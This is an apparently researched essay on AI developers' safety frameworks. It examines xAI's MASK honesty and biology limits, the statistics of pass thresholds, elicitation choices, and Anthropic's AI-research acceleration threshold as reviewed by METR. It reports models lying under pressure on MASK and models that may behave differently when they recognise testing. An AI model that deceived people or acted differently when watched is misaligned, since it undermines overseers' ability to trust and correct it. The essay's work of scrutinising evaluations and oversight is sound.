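These scores describe documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its document. The researchers acknowledge that their scoring is partly subjective and rewards the presence of a commitment more than its quality. They also think loose wording may be pragmatic while the science is uncertain. They conclude, more modestly, that outsiders would struggle to predict what these companies will do or to establish afterwards whether they kept their promises.

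Two companies wrote explicit escape clauses in 2025. xAI's policy set numeric limits but also allowed a model's expected benefits to outweigh the risks identified by a benchmark. It gave the example of a model that could help cyberattackers but would help defenders more. Some models may well fit that description, but a company that wants to release a model can nearly always describe a large benefit, and the clause didn't specify how large the benefit had to be.

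OpenAI's clause let it relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protection, but required it to acknowledge the change publicly. The reasoning behind the clause is respectable, since a company that holds back alone may lose customers without making anyone safer.

SaferAI's researchers worry about what happens when several companies measure their risk against one another. Suppose three companies have safeguards rated 9, 8 and 4, and each may relax its safeguards as long as it stays one point above the next company. The second company drops to 5, and the first then drops to 6. Both have followed their policies, but the least careful company has set the standard for all three. OpenAI's condition that a change must not meaningfully add to the overall risk is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI would be judging that risk while losing business to a rival.

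### Silence, reasons and consent

| Form of override | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | A rating agency gave more of a CDO an AAA rating than its model allowed | CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades |
| With a reason, which nobody can refuse | Kentucky judges setting bail | The recommendation changed many decisions, but judges overrode it about as often as they followed it, or more |
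| With the consent of nearby colleagues | Regional liver boards | Exceptions multiplied, on terms that differed between regions |
| With the consent of a national board under common guidance | National Liver Review Board | A smaller share of transplants involved exceptions |

The table compares different professions, so it can't prove that the form of the override caused the result, but the reasons for the differences are fairly clear. Investors couldn't object to the rating agency's adjustments because they didn't know about them. Kentucky judges gave their reasons to a court employee who had no say in the decision. The duty to give a reason would probably have constrained judges more if they had had to write the reason down and someone had regularly compared their overrides.

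Requiring consent is the strongest check, but the regional liver boards show that colleagues can come to give it as a courtesy. The same could happen on an AI company's safety committee if its members report to the executive who wants the release. Engineers from Microsoft or Google would be more independent of OpenAI than its own staff, but they might have commercial reasons to refuse, or might agree in the hope of a favour later.

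Liver reviewers also have a reason to say no that an AI committee lacks. Moving one patient up the list makes another wait longer, and that other patient has a doctor who cares about the outcome. The people who might be harmed when a company makes an exception for a risky model have no one to represent them in the decision. The second body therefore needs a duty to represent them, as a regulator has, and enough access to the tests to form its own view.

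Getting consent takes time, which an emergency may not allow. For AI, however, an urgent override will usually stop a release, and a company could let one person make that decision alone. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model does 100 times as much harm as holding back a safe one. An executive should then be more than 99 per cent sure that a model is safe before releasing it despite a failed test, but about a 1 per cent chance of danger is enough reason to hold back a model that has passed.

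Judges and AI executives also face opposite pressures. Kentucky's judges used their overrides to be stricter than the law recommended, because the public would blame them for a release that went wrong. An AI executive sees the effects of a delay immediately, in lost sales and a rival's announcement, while the harm from releasing a model may never happen or may be hard to trace to the model. If both are equally free to overrule a score, we should expect judges to detain more people and executives to release more models.

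## How many choices go into testing an AI model against a threshold?

The people who test an AI model make a dozen or more choices before they reach a verdict, and those choices partly determine whether the model's score meets the threshold. Most are ordinary decisions, such as how many questions to ask or whether to let the model search the web. If the score meets the threshold, an executive doesn't need to overrule it to deploy the model. xAI, which develops the Grok models, is a useful example because it published two numeric limits in 2025 and has published scores ever since.

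### Two limits that lasted less than a year

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), dated 20 August, set two conditions for deploying a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, from a private set that xAI had built with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. It also had to lie less than half the time on MASK, a public test of honesty. xAI used the honesty limit to guard against loss of control, since a model that deceives people may be harder for them to control.

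The December version of xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) still included both limits. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June 2026, omits them without explaining why. xAI now compares its results with "risk tiers" but publishes no values for them, and the final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". METR's survey had counted xAI as one of only two companies that relied heavily on quantitative benchmarks, so its decision to stop publishing these numbers matters for the whole industry.

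### From a question to a dishonesty score

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model believes and is intended to make someone else believe it. Each test item concerns a fact that anyone can check, such as whether the American poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 per cent (it was 11.4 per cent). The tester first gives the model a reason to lie, for example by asking for a press statement that would sound better if the rate were lower. The tester then asks about the same fact neutrally three times, and adds two indirect questions if the answer is a yes or no. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief. A second AI model reads all the answers and identifies the position each one takes, and a program records a lie if the statement made under pressure contradicts that belief.

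Many answers are neither honest nor lies, because the model dodges the question or has no consistent belief. Ren and colleagues don't count these answers as lies, but they include them in the total when calculating the dishonesty rate. Suppose a model lies on 45 items out of 100, tells the truth on 25 and does neither on 30. Its dishonesty rate is 45 per cent, which is within xAI's limit. If the tester counts only the 70 items on which the model lied or told the truth, the rate is 64 per cent and the model fails. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest rate in the paper's main list, 26.6 per cent, but no model was openly honest on more than 46 per cent of items, so Claude must have done neither on more than a quarter of them.

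The AI grader also makes mistakes. When the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, the automated result agreed with theirs 86.4 per cent of the time.

### Why one half?

xAI's frameworks give no reason for the 50 per cent limit. It first appeared in xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025), published in February, as an example of what a limit might look like.

One plausible reason for the 50 per cent limit is that most models could already meet it. Eight of the ten models in Ren and colleagues' main list lied less than half the time. xAI's own Grok 2 had the highest rate, 63 per cent. The limit therefore required xAI to improve on Grok 2, but a new model could meet it while being no more honest than a typical rival. A limit of 30 per cent would have excluded all but two of the ten.

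Nobody has shown that a model that lies 49 per cent of the time is easier to control than one that lies 51 per cent of the time. A limit of one half may appeal because it is a round number and marks the point above which a model lies more often than not. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, calls xAI's limits "near-meaningless" and argues that meeting them is little evidence of safety. That seems right about the honesty limit, but the biology limit is closer to an actual harm, because a restricted answer could help someone make a weapon.

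The timing partly favours xAI, because it had suggested the figure six months before adopting it as a limit, for models it had not yet begun to develop. But it adopted the limit on the day it reported a score of 43 per cent for Grok 4, so it knew by then that its newest model would pass.

### The scores and the changing test

| Model | Date | Dishonesty rate | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 43% | MASK |
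| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | 71.9% | MASK |
| Grok 4.1 | November 2025 | 49% when reasoning before it answers, 46% when not | MASK |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | 27% | "Modified" MASK |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 1.9% | "MASK-Rectified" |

Grok Code Fast 1 plainly failed, and xAI released it anyway. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), which describes the model and its tests, is dated six days after the framework. It compares the 71.9 per cent with Grok 4's score but doesn't mention the limit. xAI said it expected people to use the model for programming and not as a general assistant, so the result raised no serious concerns. That may well be true, but *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that the limit had no exception for programming models. xAI's draft would also have allowed a release if the model's benefits outweighed the risk, but xAI didn't make that argument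 in the card. The published number let an outsider without expertise spot the breach, as the case for fixed numbers predicts, but it didn't stop the release.

Grok 4's deception score depends on whether the test includes an instruction to be honest. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports that adding this instruction to the system prompt, the text a developer places before a conversation, sharply reduced the model's rate of deception. xAI included the instruction in the product, so it was fair to test the model with it. A tester who wanted to assess the model itself would have removed the instruction and got a higher rate, which the card doesn't give.

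Grok 4.1 passed by one percentage point, according to xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025). MASK has 1,000 public questions, so about ten more lies would have made it fail. If xAI's grader disagreed with people as often as the one Ren and colleagues checked, about 136 of the 1,000 grades would differ from a person's. Some of those errors would cancel out, but a margin of ten questions is still weak evidence that the model met the threshold.

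The test then changed. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) uses a modified version of MASK without describing the modification. It gives no score for the setup in which several copies of the model work together, because running the test means replacing instructions that those copies need. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) uses a version that doesn't count an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role.

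That correction is defensible, since an actor who says something false on stage isn't lying. Some MASK items also ask the model to write text that could mislead other people, and the user is arguably more to blame for that than the model. But Ren and colleagues had already tried to leave out obvious role-play when they wrote the questions, so xAI seems to have defined role-play differently. xAI didn't publish any model's score under both kinds of grading, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the fall from 27 per cent to about 2 came from more honest models and how much from the new grading.

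### How sure does a pass have to be?

xAI's biology limit was an answer rate below 5 per cent. Suppose a tester asks 100 restricted questions and the model answers four. The measured rate is 4 per cent, so the model passes. But another 100 questions of the same kind might have produced two answers or eight. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval, which shows the range of underlying rates that fit the result reasonably well, runs from 1.1 to 9.9 per cent. If the tester requires the whole interval to be below 5 per cent, the model fails.

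| Answers | Measured rate | Upper end of the 95% interval | Verdict by measured rate | Verdict by upper end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 100 | 4% | 9.9% | Pass | Fail |
| 40 of 1,000 | 4% | 5.4% | Pass | Fail |
| 0 of 50 | 0% | 7.1% | Pass | Fail |
| 0 of 100 | 0% | 3.6% | Pass | Pass |

This interval allows for errors in both directions. A tester who only worries that the true rate is too high can use a one-sided limit, which is 8.9 per cent for four answers in 100 and still fails. On the same one-sided basis, a model that answers nothing needs to face at least 59 questions. If its true rate were 5 per cent, the chance that it would refuse all of them is

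*0.95⁵⁹ = 0.048*

which is just under one in twenty. With 58 questions, the chance is just over.

Under the lenient reading, a model with a true rate of 7 per cent, which should fail, has about a one-in-six chance of passing by answering four or fewer of 100 questions. The strict reading has a 70 per cent chance of failing an acceptable model with a true rate of 2 per cent, because answering even one of the 59 questions is enough to fail. Asking more questions reduces both kinds of error, but somebody still has to decide which kind is worse. xAI's framework set the cutoff but did not specify how many questions to ask or how certain the result had to be.

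The same calculation applies to Grok 4.1's honesty score. If we treat the 1,000 questions as a sample of all the situations where a model might lie, the interval around 49 per cent runs from about 46 to 52.

A tester also has to decide what counts as one chance to answer. A model that gives a dangerous answer 2 per cent of the time may look safe, but a person who is refused can try again. Over ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one answer is

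*1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 0.18*

or 18 per cent. Real attempts aren't fully independent, because a model that refuses a question once will often refuse it again. A clever user, on the other hand, learns from each refusal. Neither effect shows up if the tester asks every question once.

### Which questions count?

xAI keeps its set of restricted questions private, and *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* complains that the company didn't report whether Grok Code Fast 1 had met the biology limit. But xAI's model cards contain results from several similar tests, and they show how much depends on the questions.

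| Model | Test | Share answered or let through |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 | Restricted biology questions, put directly to the filter | 3% |
| Grok 4.1 | Restricted biology questions with text meant to fool the filter | 20% |
| Grok 4.20 | Harmful requests in a chat | 0% |
| Grok 4.20 | Harmful tasks to carry out with tools | 30% |
| Grok 4.6 | Dangerous biology requests | 0% |
| Grok 4.6 | Severe biology requests that aren't openly malicious | 9.3% |

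With a limit of 5 per cent, each model passes one of its two tests and fails the other. The filter in the Grok 4.1 results is software that screens questions before the model answers them. The model may still refuse a question that gets past the filter, so the share of questions answered could be lower than the share that got through. The framework didn't specify whether attempts to fool the filter counted, though anyone serious about making a weapon would presumably try to fool it.

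The two Grok 4.6 tests differ in their safeguards as well as their questions, because xAI generally ran its biology tests without the safeguards in the released product. Many of the people who ask questions like those in the harder test are legitimate researchers, so refusing every such question would also deny them answers. xAI has to decide which biology is too dangerous to explain before it can count how often the model explains it.

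The language of the questions also matters. xAI had written its general set of harmful requests in six languages, but found while testing Grok 4.1 that its earlier model cards had reported results only for the English ones. Grok 4 had answered almost none of the English requests. Grok 4.1, tested in all six languages, answered 7 per cent when it reasoned first and 5 per cent when it didn't. xAI disclosed the mistake and warned readers not to compare the new results with the old. A company could also choose English-only testing on purpose and describe it as a sensible way to save resources.

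### How hard do the testers try?

Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out what a model can do, through prompts, tools and extra training. A company has an incentive to try less hard when a high score would restrict its model. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note that an AI system's capabilities depend on the prompts, tools and other software around it. Partly for this reason, they consider existing methods of anticipating misuse immature.

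Grok 4 has at least three scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in laboratory work with viruses. According to xAI, it scored 60 per cent through the interface that programmers use and 71 per cent in the consumer app. The app may have done better because it gave the model more tools, though the app did slightly worse on another biology test. When xAI compared Grok 4 with a newer model in April 2026, it gave Grok 4's score as 55 per cent and didn't explain the change. These differences wouldn't affect a cutoff set at the average expert's score of 22.1 per cent, because all three scores are far above it. But a cutoff of 65 per cent would have stopped the app and allowed the programmers' version.

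Developers can also let a model reason for longer. Grok 4.6 scored 53 per cent on a test of electronics design at its "high" setting and 60 per cent at a higher one. On a programming test, the higher setting added less than a point. xAI reported results at the higher setting for several commercially useful skills, but only at "high" for hacking and dangerous biology. The higher setting might make little difference on biology questions that mainly require knowledge. Still, a cautious tester would use the strongest setting for the skills that could do the most harm.

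xAI's practice was better in other respects. It removed the safeguards before measuring dangerous capabilities, so that refusals wouldn't hide what the model could do. It also gave outside testers an unrestricted version of Grok 4.6, and they confirmed its own results on hacking. Models may behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested, which extra effort doesn't necessarily fix.

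Testers then have to decide how reliably a model must succeed. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. Suppose a model completes half of the tasks that take a person five hours and 80 per cent of those that take one hour. Its horizon is five hours if the tester requires 50 per cent success and one hour if the tester requires 80 per cent. The model would therefore cross a two-hour cutoff only if the tester used the 50 per cent requirement.

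A success rate of 50 per cent is sensible for tracking progress, because testers would need many more tasks to measure 99 per cent success accurately. The right rate for a safety decision depends on the danger. A company that wants to hand its research over to a model needs it to be reliable, but a model that succeeds 1 per cent of the time may be enough for a criminal who can attack a thousand companies. If a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving a hacking problem on each independent attempt, it has a 65 per cent chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. xAI's draft cited a hacking score of 35 per cent, which the best model achieved with ten attempts at each problem. The company's later model cards report a success rate without mentioning repeated attempts, so the scores may not be comparable.

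### Compared with what?

Testers also need a baseline for a model's marginal risk, the danger it adds, and xAI has used several. It concluded that Grok Code Fast 1 didn't meaningfully change the risks because the model was weaker than Grok 4. It concluded that Grok 4.20 didn't substantially increase the danger because the model was no better at hacking than the best models available. For Grok 4.6, xAI described the improvement over Grok 4.5 in dangerous biology as limited, and added that the model would give little practical help to someone already trained.

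Grok 4.6 scored 67.4 per cent on the virology test. These are the comparisons a company could make:

| Baseline | Baseline score | Grok 4.6's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 65.5% | 1.9 points |
| Best models in January 2025 | 35.4% | 32.0 points |
| Average expert virologist | 22.1% | 45.3 points |

The scores don't all come from exactly the same version of the test, so the larger gaps are approximate. But if a company's rule restricted any model that raised the score by at least ten points, Grok 4.6 would pass when compared with its predecessor and fail when compared with either older baseline.

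A company that releases a weaker model alongside a stronger one may be right that the release changes little, but using each model as the baseline for the next can lead to the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum describes. The comparison with trained users also leaves out students, who may gain far more from a model than virologists do.

Ziosi and colleagues follow established risk management standards and place the choice of criteria at the planning stage, before anyone identifies or estimates a risk. A company that first names its baseline in the document announcing a model could have chosen it after seeing the scores.

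### When a model outgrows the test

xAI's February 2025 draft suggested example limits for six tests of dangerous biology and hacking skills. On four of them, existing models had already scored above the limit. For example, the limit for one multiple-choice biology test was 65 per cent, but OpenAI's GPT-4 had scored 82.2. xAI probably meant to test its models with their safeguards on, in which case a capable model could still pass by refusing to answer. It dropped these limits from the August framework, and its model cards report results on such tests with the safeguards off, so the published scores can't show whether a model would have met the limits in the draft.

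On the same multiple-choice test, Grok 4 scored 87 per cent, Grok 4.5 about 91 and Grok 4.6 exactly 90. xAI calls Grok 4.6 its most capable model, so the slight fall probably reflects the test more than the model's knowledge of biology. Once most models score about 90 per cent, a cutoff of 80 restricts all of them and a cutoff of 95 none.

xAI has responded to high scores in several ways. When Grok 4 far outperformed human experts in virology, it added filters for biological weapons, which is what a capability threshold is supposed to make a company do. It also questioned the comparison, writing in the Grok 4.1 card that the human scores probably underestimate experts with experience of the particular subject. This may be correct, but it is a convenient point to make after the model has won.

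The company has also moved to harder tests. Grok 4.6 scored 47.8 per cent on an internal test of virology and biosecurity, which leaves room for later models to improve. It scored 79.6 per cent on a laboratory test that requires written answers instead of multiple choice, while Grok 4.5 scored 87 per cent. Harder tests are a good way to keep measuring, but a cutoff for an old test doesn't apply to a new one. Someone has to set a new cutoff, usually after seeing how the first models perform.

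The last option is to rely more on people. Under the 2026 framework, xAI also considers evidence such as attempts by human experts to get dangerous help from the model, and how reliable its tests were. This is sensible when the tests have stopped working, but it makes the verdict difficult to check. xAI states that Grok 4.6 scored below the framework's safety thresholds for dangerous knowledge, but the published framework contains no figure for those thresholds, so readers can't compare the model's 67.4 per cent in virology with them.

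### From a score to a chance of harm

Even an accurate test score doesn't give the probability that somebody will be hurt. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* starts from a tolerable level of harm, as Koessler and colleagues do. It recommends that a company then set its limits in pairs, so that a model reaching a certain capability score needs safeguards that reach a certain score too. All twelve companies in that study scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would tolerate. In its 2026 framework, xAI promises to estimate the probability and severity of harm, using sources that include incident records, forecasts and interviews with experts.

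A quantitative risk model combines such estimates. Suppose an attack has five steps, and a panel of experts thinks that an attacker using the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing each one. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all five is

*0.5⁵ = 0.031*

or about 3 per cent. A second panel that puts each step at 40 per cent gets a total of 1 per cent. If the company's cutoff is 2 per cent, the two panels reach opposite verdicts, although neither would think the other's view of any one step unreasonable.

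The assumption of independence matters even more. If half of all attackers had the skill to complete every step and the other half couldn't complete any, the average chance at each step would still be 50 per cent, but the chance of completing all five would also be 50 per cent, rather than the roughly 3 per cent that independence implies. Real attackers are somewhere between these two cases, and testing the model can't show where.

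An analyst must also combine estimates from experts who disagree. Suppose three experts put the yearly chance of a disaster at 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. The ordinary average is about 1 in 2,700, mostly because of the highest estimate. The geometric mean, found by multiplying the three estimates and taking the cube root, is 1 in 10,000. If the cutoff is 1 in 5,000, the model fails under the ordinary average but passes under the geometric mean. Statisticians can defend either method, so a company that hasn't chosen one beforehand can pick the one that gives the result it wants.

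Risk models are still useful, because they force people to write down assumptions that a critic can then change and test.

### Fixing the choices in advance

A company could make nearly all of these choices before it tests the model. It could publish a protocol that specifies the questions, the languages, the system prompt, the tools, the reasoning setting, the number of attempts, the treatment of evasive answers, the baseline and the required level of confidence. Whoever ran the test would then have about as much discretion as the clerk who added up points on an early credit scorecard. Medical researchers register plans for clinical trials for much the same reason.

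Ren and colleagues did much of this for MASK. They published 1,000 questions, the grading rules and the code, so anyone with access to a model can repeat the test. They also kept 500 questions private to help detect models that had learned the public ones. xAI set the test and the cutoff in August 2025, which is why its failure with Grok Code Fast 1 was so obvious. But it didn't commit to a version of the test, and its two later changes both affected the grading or the questions in ways outsiders couldn't reproduce from the model cards.

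Whenever a company changes a test, it could score one existing model under both versions to show how much the change affects the results. If Grok 4.20 had scored 27 per cent on the modified MASK and 3 per cent on the rectified one, readers would know that the change in grading explained most of the improvement. If it had instead scored 25 per cent on the rectified version, they could attribute the improvement to Grok 4.6 being more honest.

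Independent testers would help too. Outside companies ran many of the tests of Grok 4.6's programming and office work, and Scale AI tested how the model handled radiological and nuclear requests. The model card lists no outside evaluator for the honesty score or for most of the biology results. xAI corrected several results, including the one for honesty, five days after the card's original date. The company deserves credit for announcing the correction, but a buyer or regulator who relied on the first version would have had the wrong figure.

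With a fixed protocol, developers can train a model to do well on the known questions. A company could reduce this problem by having an outside body hold a fresh set of questions. But the people who write the protocol would still know which choices were likely to let the next model pass.

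## What did AI developers do when they neared their own thresholds?

xAI dropped its two published limits after less than a year. Anthropic kept its main number, a doubling in the pace of AI progress, throughout 2026, but it rewrote the rule around that number twice. By November Anthropic and an outside evaluator had both applied the rule to the company's own research. They gave several different answers, mostly because the rule left them choices about what to compare with what.

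### How the wording changed

AI that speeds up AI research could bring on other dangers faster than anyone can prepare for them. Anthropic added a threshold for this capability to its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024. In March 2025 it split that threshold into a lower one for models that could fully automate entry-level research and a higher one for models that could dramatically accelerate progress.

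In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold. But in its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that ruling out a crossing took assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk that the model would commit sabotage, much as it would have had to if the model had crossed the threshold. Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed the lower threshold, and a separate entry on sabotage in that version covers much of the same concern.

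After that revision, crossing a threshold no longer automatically stopped training or release. Anthropic had previously promised not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It replaced that promise with plans for its own safety work and more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it could not commit to following alone. Its reason, which may be right, was that if one developer paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

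The remaining threshold for AI research then changed twice more:

| Version | What crosses the threshold | Compared with | Where the trend leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0, 24 February | A model that "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" | Progress from 2018 to 2024 | No condition |
| 3.1, 2 April | Anthropic will "observe or expect" a doubled rate of progress in "AI aggregate capabilities" | The rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI | It "could lead to even greater acceleration" |
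| 3.4, 8 July | The same | That rate, and also the fastest extended progress Anthropic has seen without such help, over at least three generations of models | It "seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration" |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) also added another way to cross this threshold. A model crosses it if the model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. Versions 3.2 and 3.3 left the threshold unchanged, and the added criterion is still in force.

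Anthropic described the April revision as mostly a clarification. Some readers had taken the February wording to mean doubling researchers' productivity, but Anthropic explained that it meant doubling the pace of progress, which is very different. In Anthropic's example, developers in an ordinary year use 3 times as much computing power and make their algorithms 3 times as efficient, so effective computing power grows by a factor of 9. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, so effective computing power has to grow by a factor of 81. If computing power still only triples, the algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress.

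Researchers would have to speed up by even more than that, because they also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which people and experiments matter equally:

*progress in algorithms = √(research labour × computing power for experiments)*

If researchers work twice as fast with the same computing power, algorithms improve only about 1.4 times as fast. Since algorithms account for half of the progress in Anthropic's example, the overall pace rises by about a fifth. Cotra estimates that researchers might have to work around ten times as fast to double the overall pace. The reading Anthropic chose in April was therefore much harder to satisfy than the one it ruled out.

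The July revision again made the threshold harder to meet. Suppose models gained 16 points a year on some index before AI helped much and now gain 22, but would now gain only 10 without AI's help because the easy discoveries are running out. Under the April wording, this counts as a doubling because 22 is more than twice 10. The July wording also requires the current pace to be at least twice the earlier one, or 32 points a year, so this no longer counts.

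Anthropic defends this change in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The threshold is meant to catch progress that feeds on itself, and if AI only makes up for a slowdown from other causes, progress may continue at a steady rate. The argument is reasonable, but both of July's changes made the threshold harder to cross, and they took effect a week before the date on which Anthropic's next report would judge its models. Anthropic also wrote that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

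### The public and private versions of the August report

Anthropic published that report on 14 August, and it covered the company's models up to 15 July. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) quoted its statement that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code that went into Anthropic's products. AI had made research significantly faster, but Anthropic did not believe it was twice as fast.

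Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low". According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it was noticeably less confident in that rating than before, because models had become too capable for its best tests of research tasks to measure, and it had to rely more on estimates of its own pace.

Anthropic was less sure of those estimates in private. METR read an unredacted version of the report, which put the central estimate of the speed-up just below two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic thought this figure more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from the figures in the unredacted report.

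The public claim of "less than two" was consistent with that number. But nobody could measure the speed-up precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so a reader who took the claim to mean that the speed-up was well below the threshold was mistaken. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that July's models posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also thought it "plausible that they [Anthropic] had crossed their early warning threshold at the time", meaning that it could not rule this out. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by July.

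### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published a broader study on the same day, the most thorough outside measurement so far of any company's AI research threshold. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined Anthropic's data on test scores, computing power, staffing and use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

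METR's main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. The evaluators compared how fast the scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Method | Recent pace as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 |
| Main analysis, allowing for error in the scores | 1.5 to 2.8 |
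| Other ways of analysing the same data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The wide range in the third row comes largely from assumptions about how the difficulty of the test questions is distributed, and METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. An evaluator who wanted a particular answer could have found a defensible method that produced it, so it matters that METR published the whole range.

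Unreleased models had a large effect on the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looks only at released models can still argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and then continued at the old rate. Anthropic had estimated at least 1.5 in one model's documentation and about 1.7 in another's. The figure reached 1.9 when METR added the latest internal models, a calculation that outsiders could not have made from public releases.

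Anthropic could decline individual requests from METR, and METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models itself, according to Brinsa. METR therefore relied on Anthropic for the scores, though it checked the company's calculations and questioned its staff.

### Most of the best evidence stayed secret

Anthropic also had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's study. METR wrote in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

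Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and the officer responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. Both reasons are believable, but they are hard to separate because the facts that would best show whether AI is speeding up research are often facts about how to speed it up. A sincere safety argument and a commercial one therefore lead Anthropic to redact the same pages.

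But a developer can keep a method from rivals without keeping it from a regulator. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress use its legal powers to obtain the full report. When the GAO audited the Delaware River project, it could publish each error with a dollar figure, whereas METR could often say only that it had seen important evidence. METR conceded that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

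The terms of METR's work had improved during the year, though. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic allowed it and redacted nothing, but METR's review relied only on the company's internal report. By November METR had far more data and a right to reveal when redactions affected its conclusions.

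An earlier outside review had also found faults. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February report, which used a staff survey to argue that no model was close to automating research. The sample was small, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR thought the survey evidence was inadequate, but it agreed that the risk was very low, based on other evidence that had appeared since. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report. An evaluator that can't impose a decision can therefore still publicly correct a developer's claims, especially if it is allowed to describe the evidence.

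### Two answers, a day apart

Anthropic was meanwhile preparing to sell shares to the public and had to warn investors about risks in its prospectus. In the first version, filed on 26 October, the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after the acceleration had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already occurred. It also wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

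On 9 November Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. The company did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The model didn't seem close to replacing all of Anthropic's researchers.

The next day Anthropic amended its prospectus again, now saying it had determined that it had met the threshold. It based this determination on its expectations for future models and its "overall rate of progress", not on what current models had shown. It also deleted a sentence stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Zinner, who compared the three versions, found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

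Zinner thinks both documents can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. That is correct, but it also means the question of whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold had no single answer under its own rule.

| Date | Who answered | What they judged | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic | Speed-up from AI as of 15 July | Less than double |
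| 5 November | METR | Models as of 15 July | Plausibly crossed |
| 5 November | METR | Pace on well-specified tasks up to October | About double, without a verdict on the threshold |
| 6 November | Cotra | METR's published findings | Apparently already crossed |
| 9 November | Anthropic | Mythos 5.2 | Not crossed, with some uncertainty |
| 10 November | Anthropic | Future models and the overall pace | Crossed |

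Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted evidence.

### The choices that separated the answers

METR compared Anthropic's recent pace with its pace from March 2024 to October 2025, which may differ from the baseline in the policy, the fastest extended progress without significant help from AI. Anthropic progressed relatively slowly for a stretch before late 2025, which could make the later rise look larger than it was. If its best three generations before then had improved 20 per cent faster than the average for METR's period, a ratio of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6. Anterola and colleagues had earlier calculated a ratio of 2.66 for Mythos Preview, using a baseline drawn through only two older models.

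The measured speedup also depends on the kind of task. METR's estimate covers work with clear instructions and gradeable results, but the policy refers to aggregate capabilities. If models improved twice as fast on well-specified tasks and 1.2 times as fast on open-ended ones, such as deciding which experiment to run next, an index that weighted both equally would show a ratio of 1.6. Since tests of open-ended work are scarce, a company that relies on existing tests will mostly measure well-specified tasks, where AI improves fastest.

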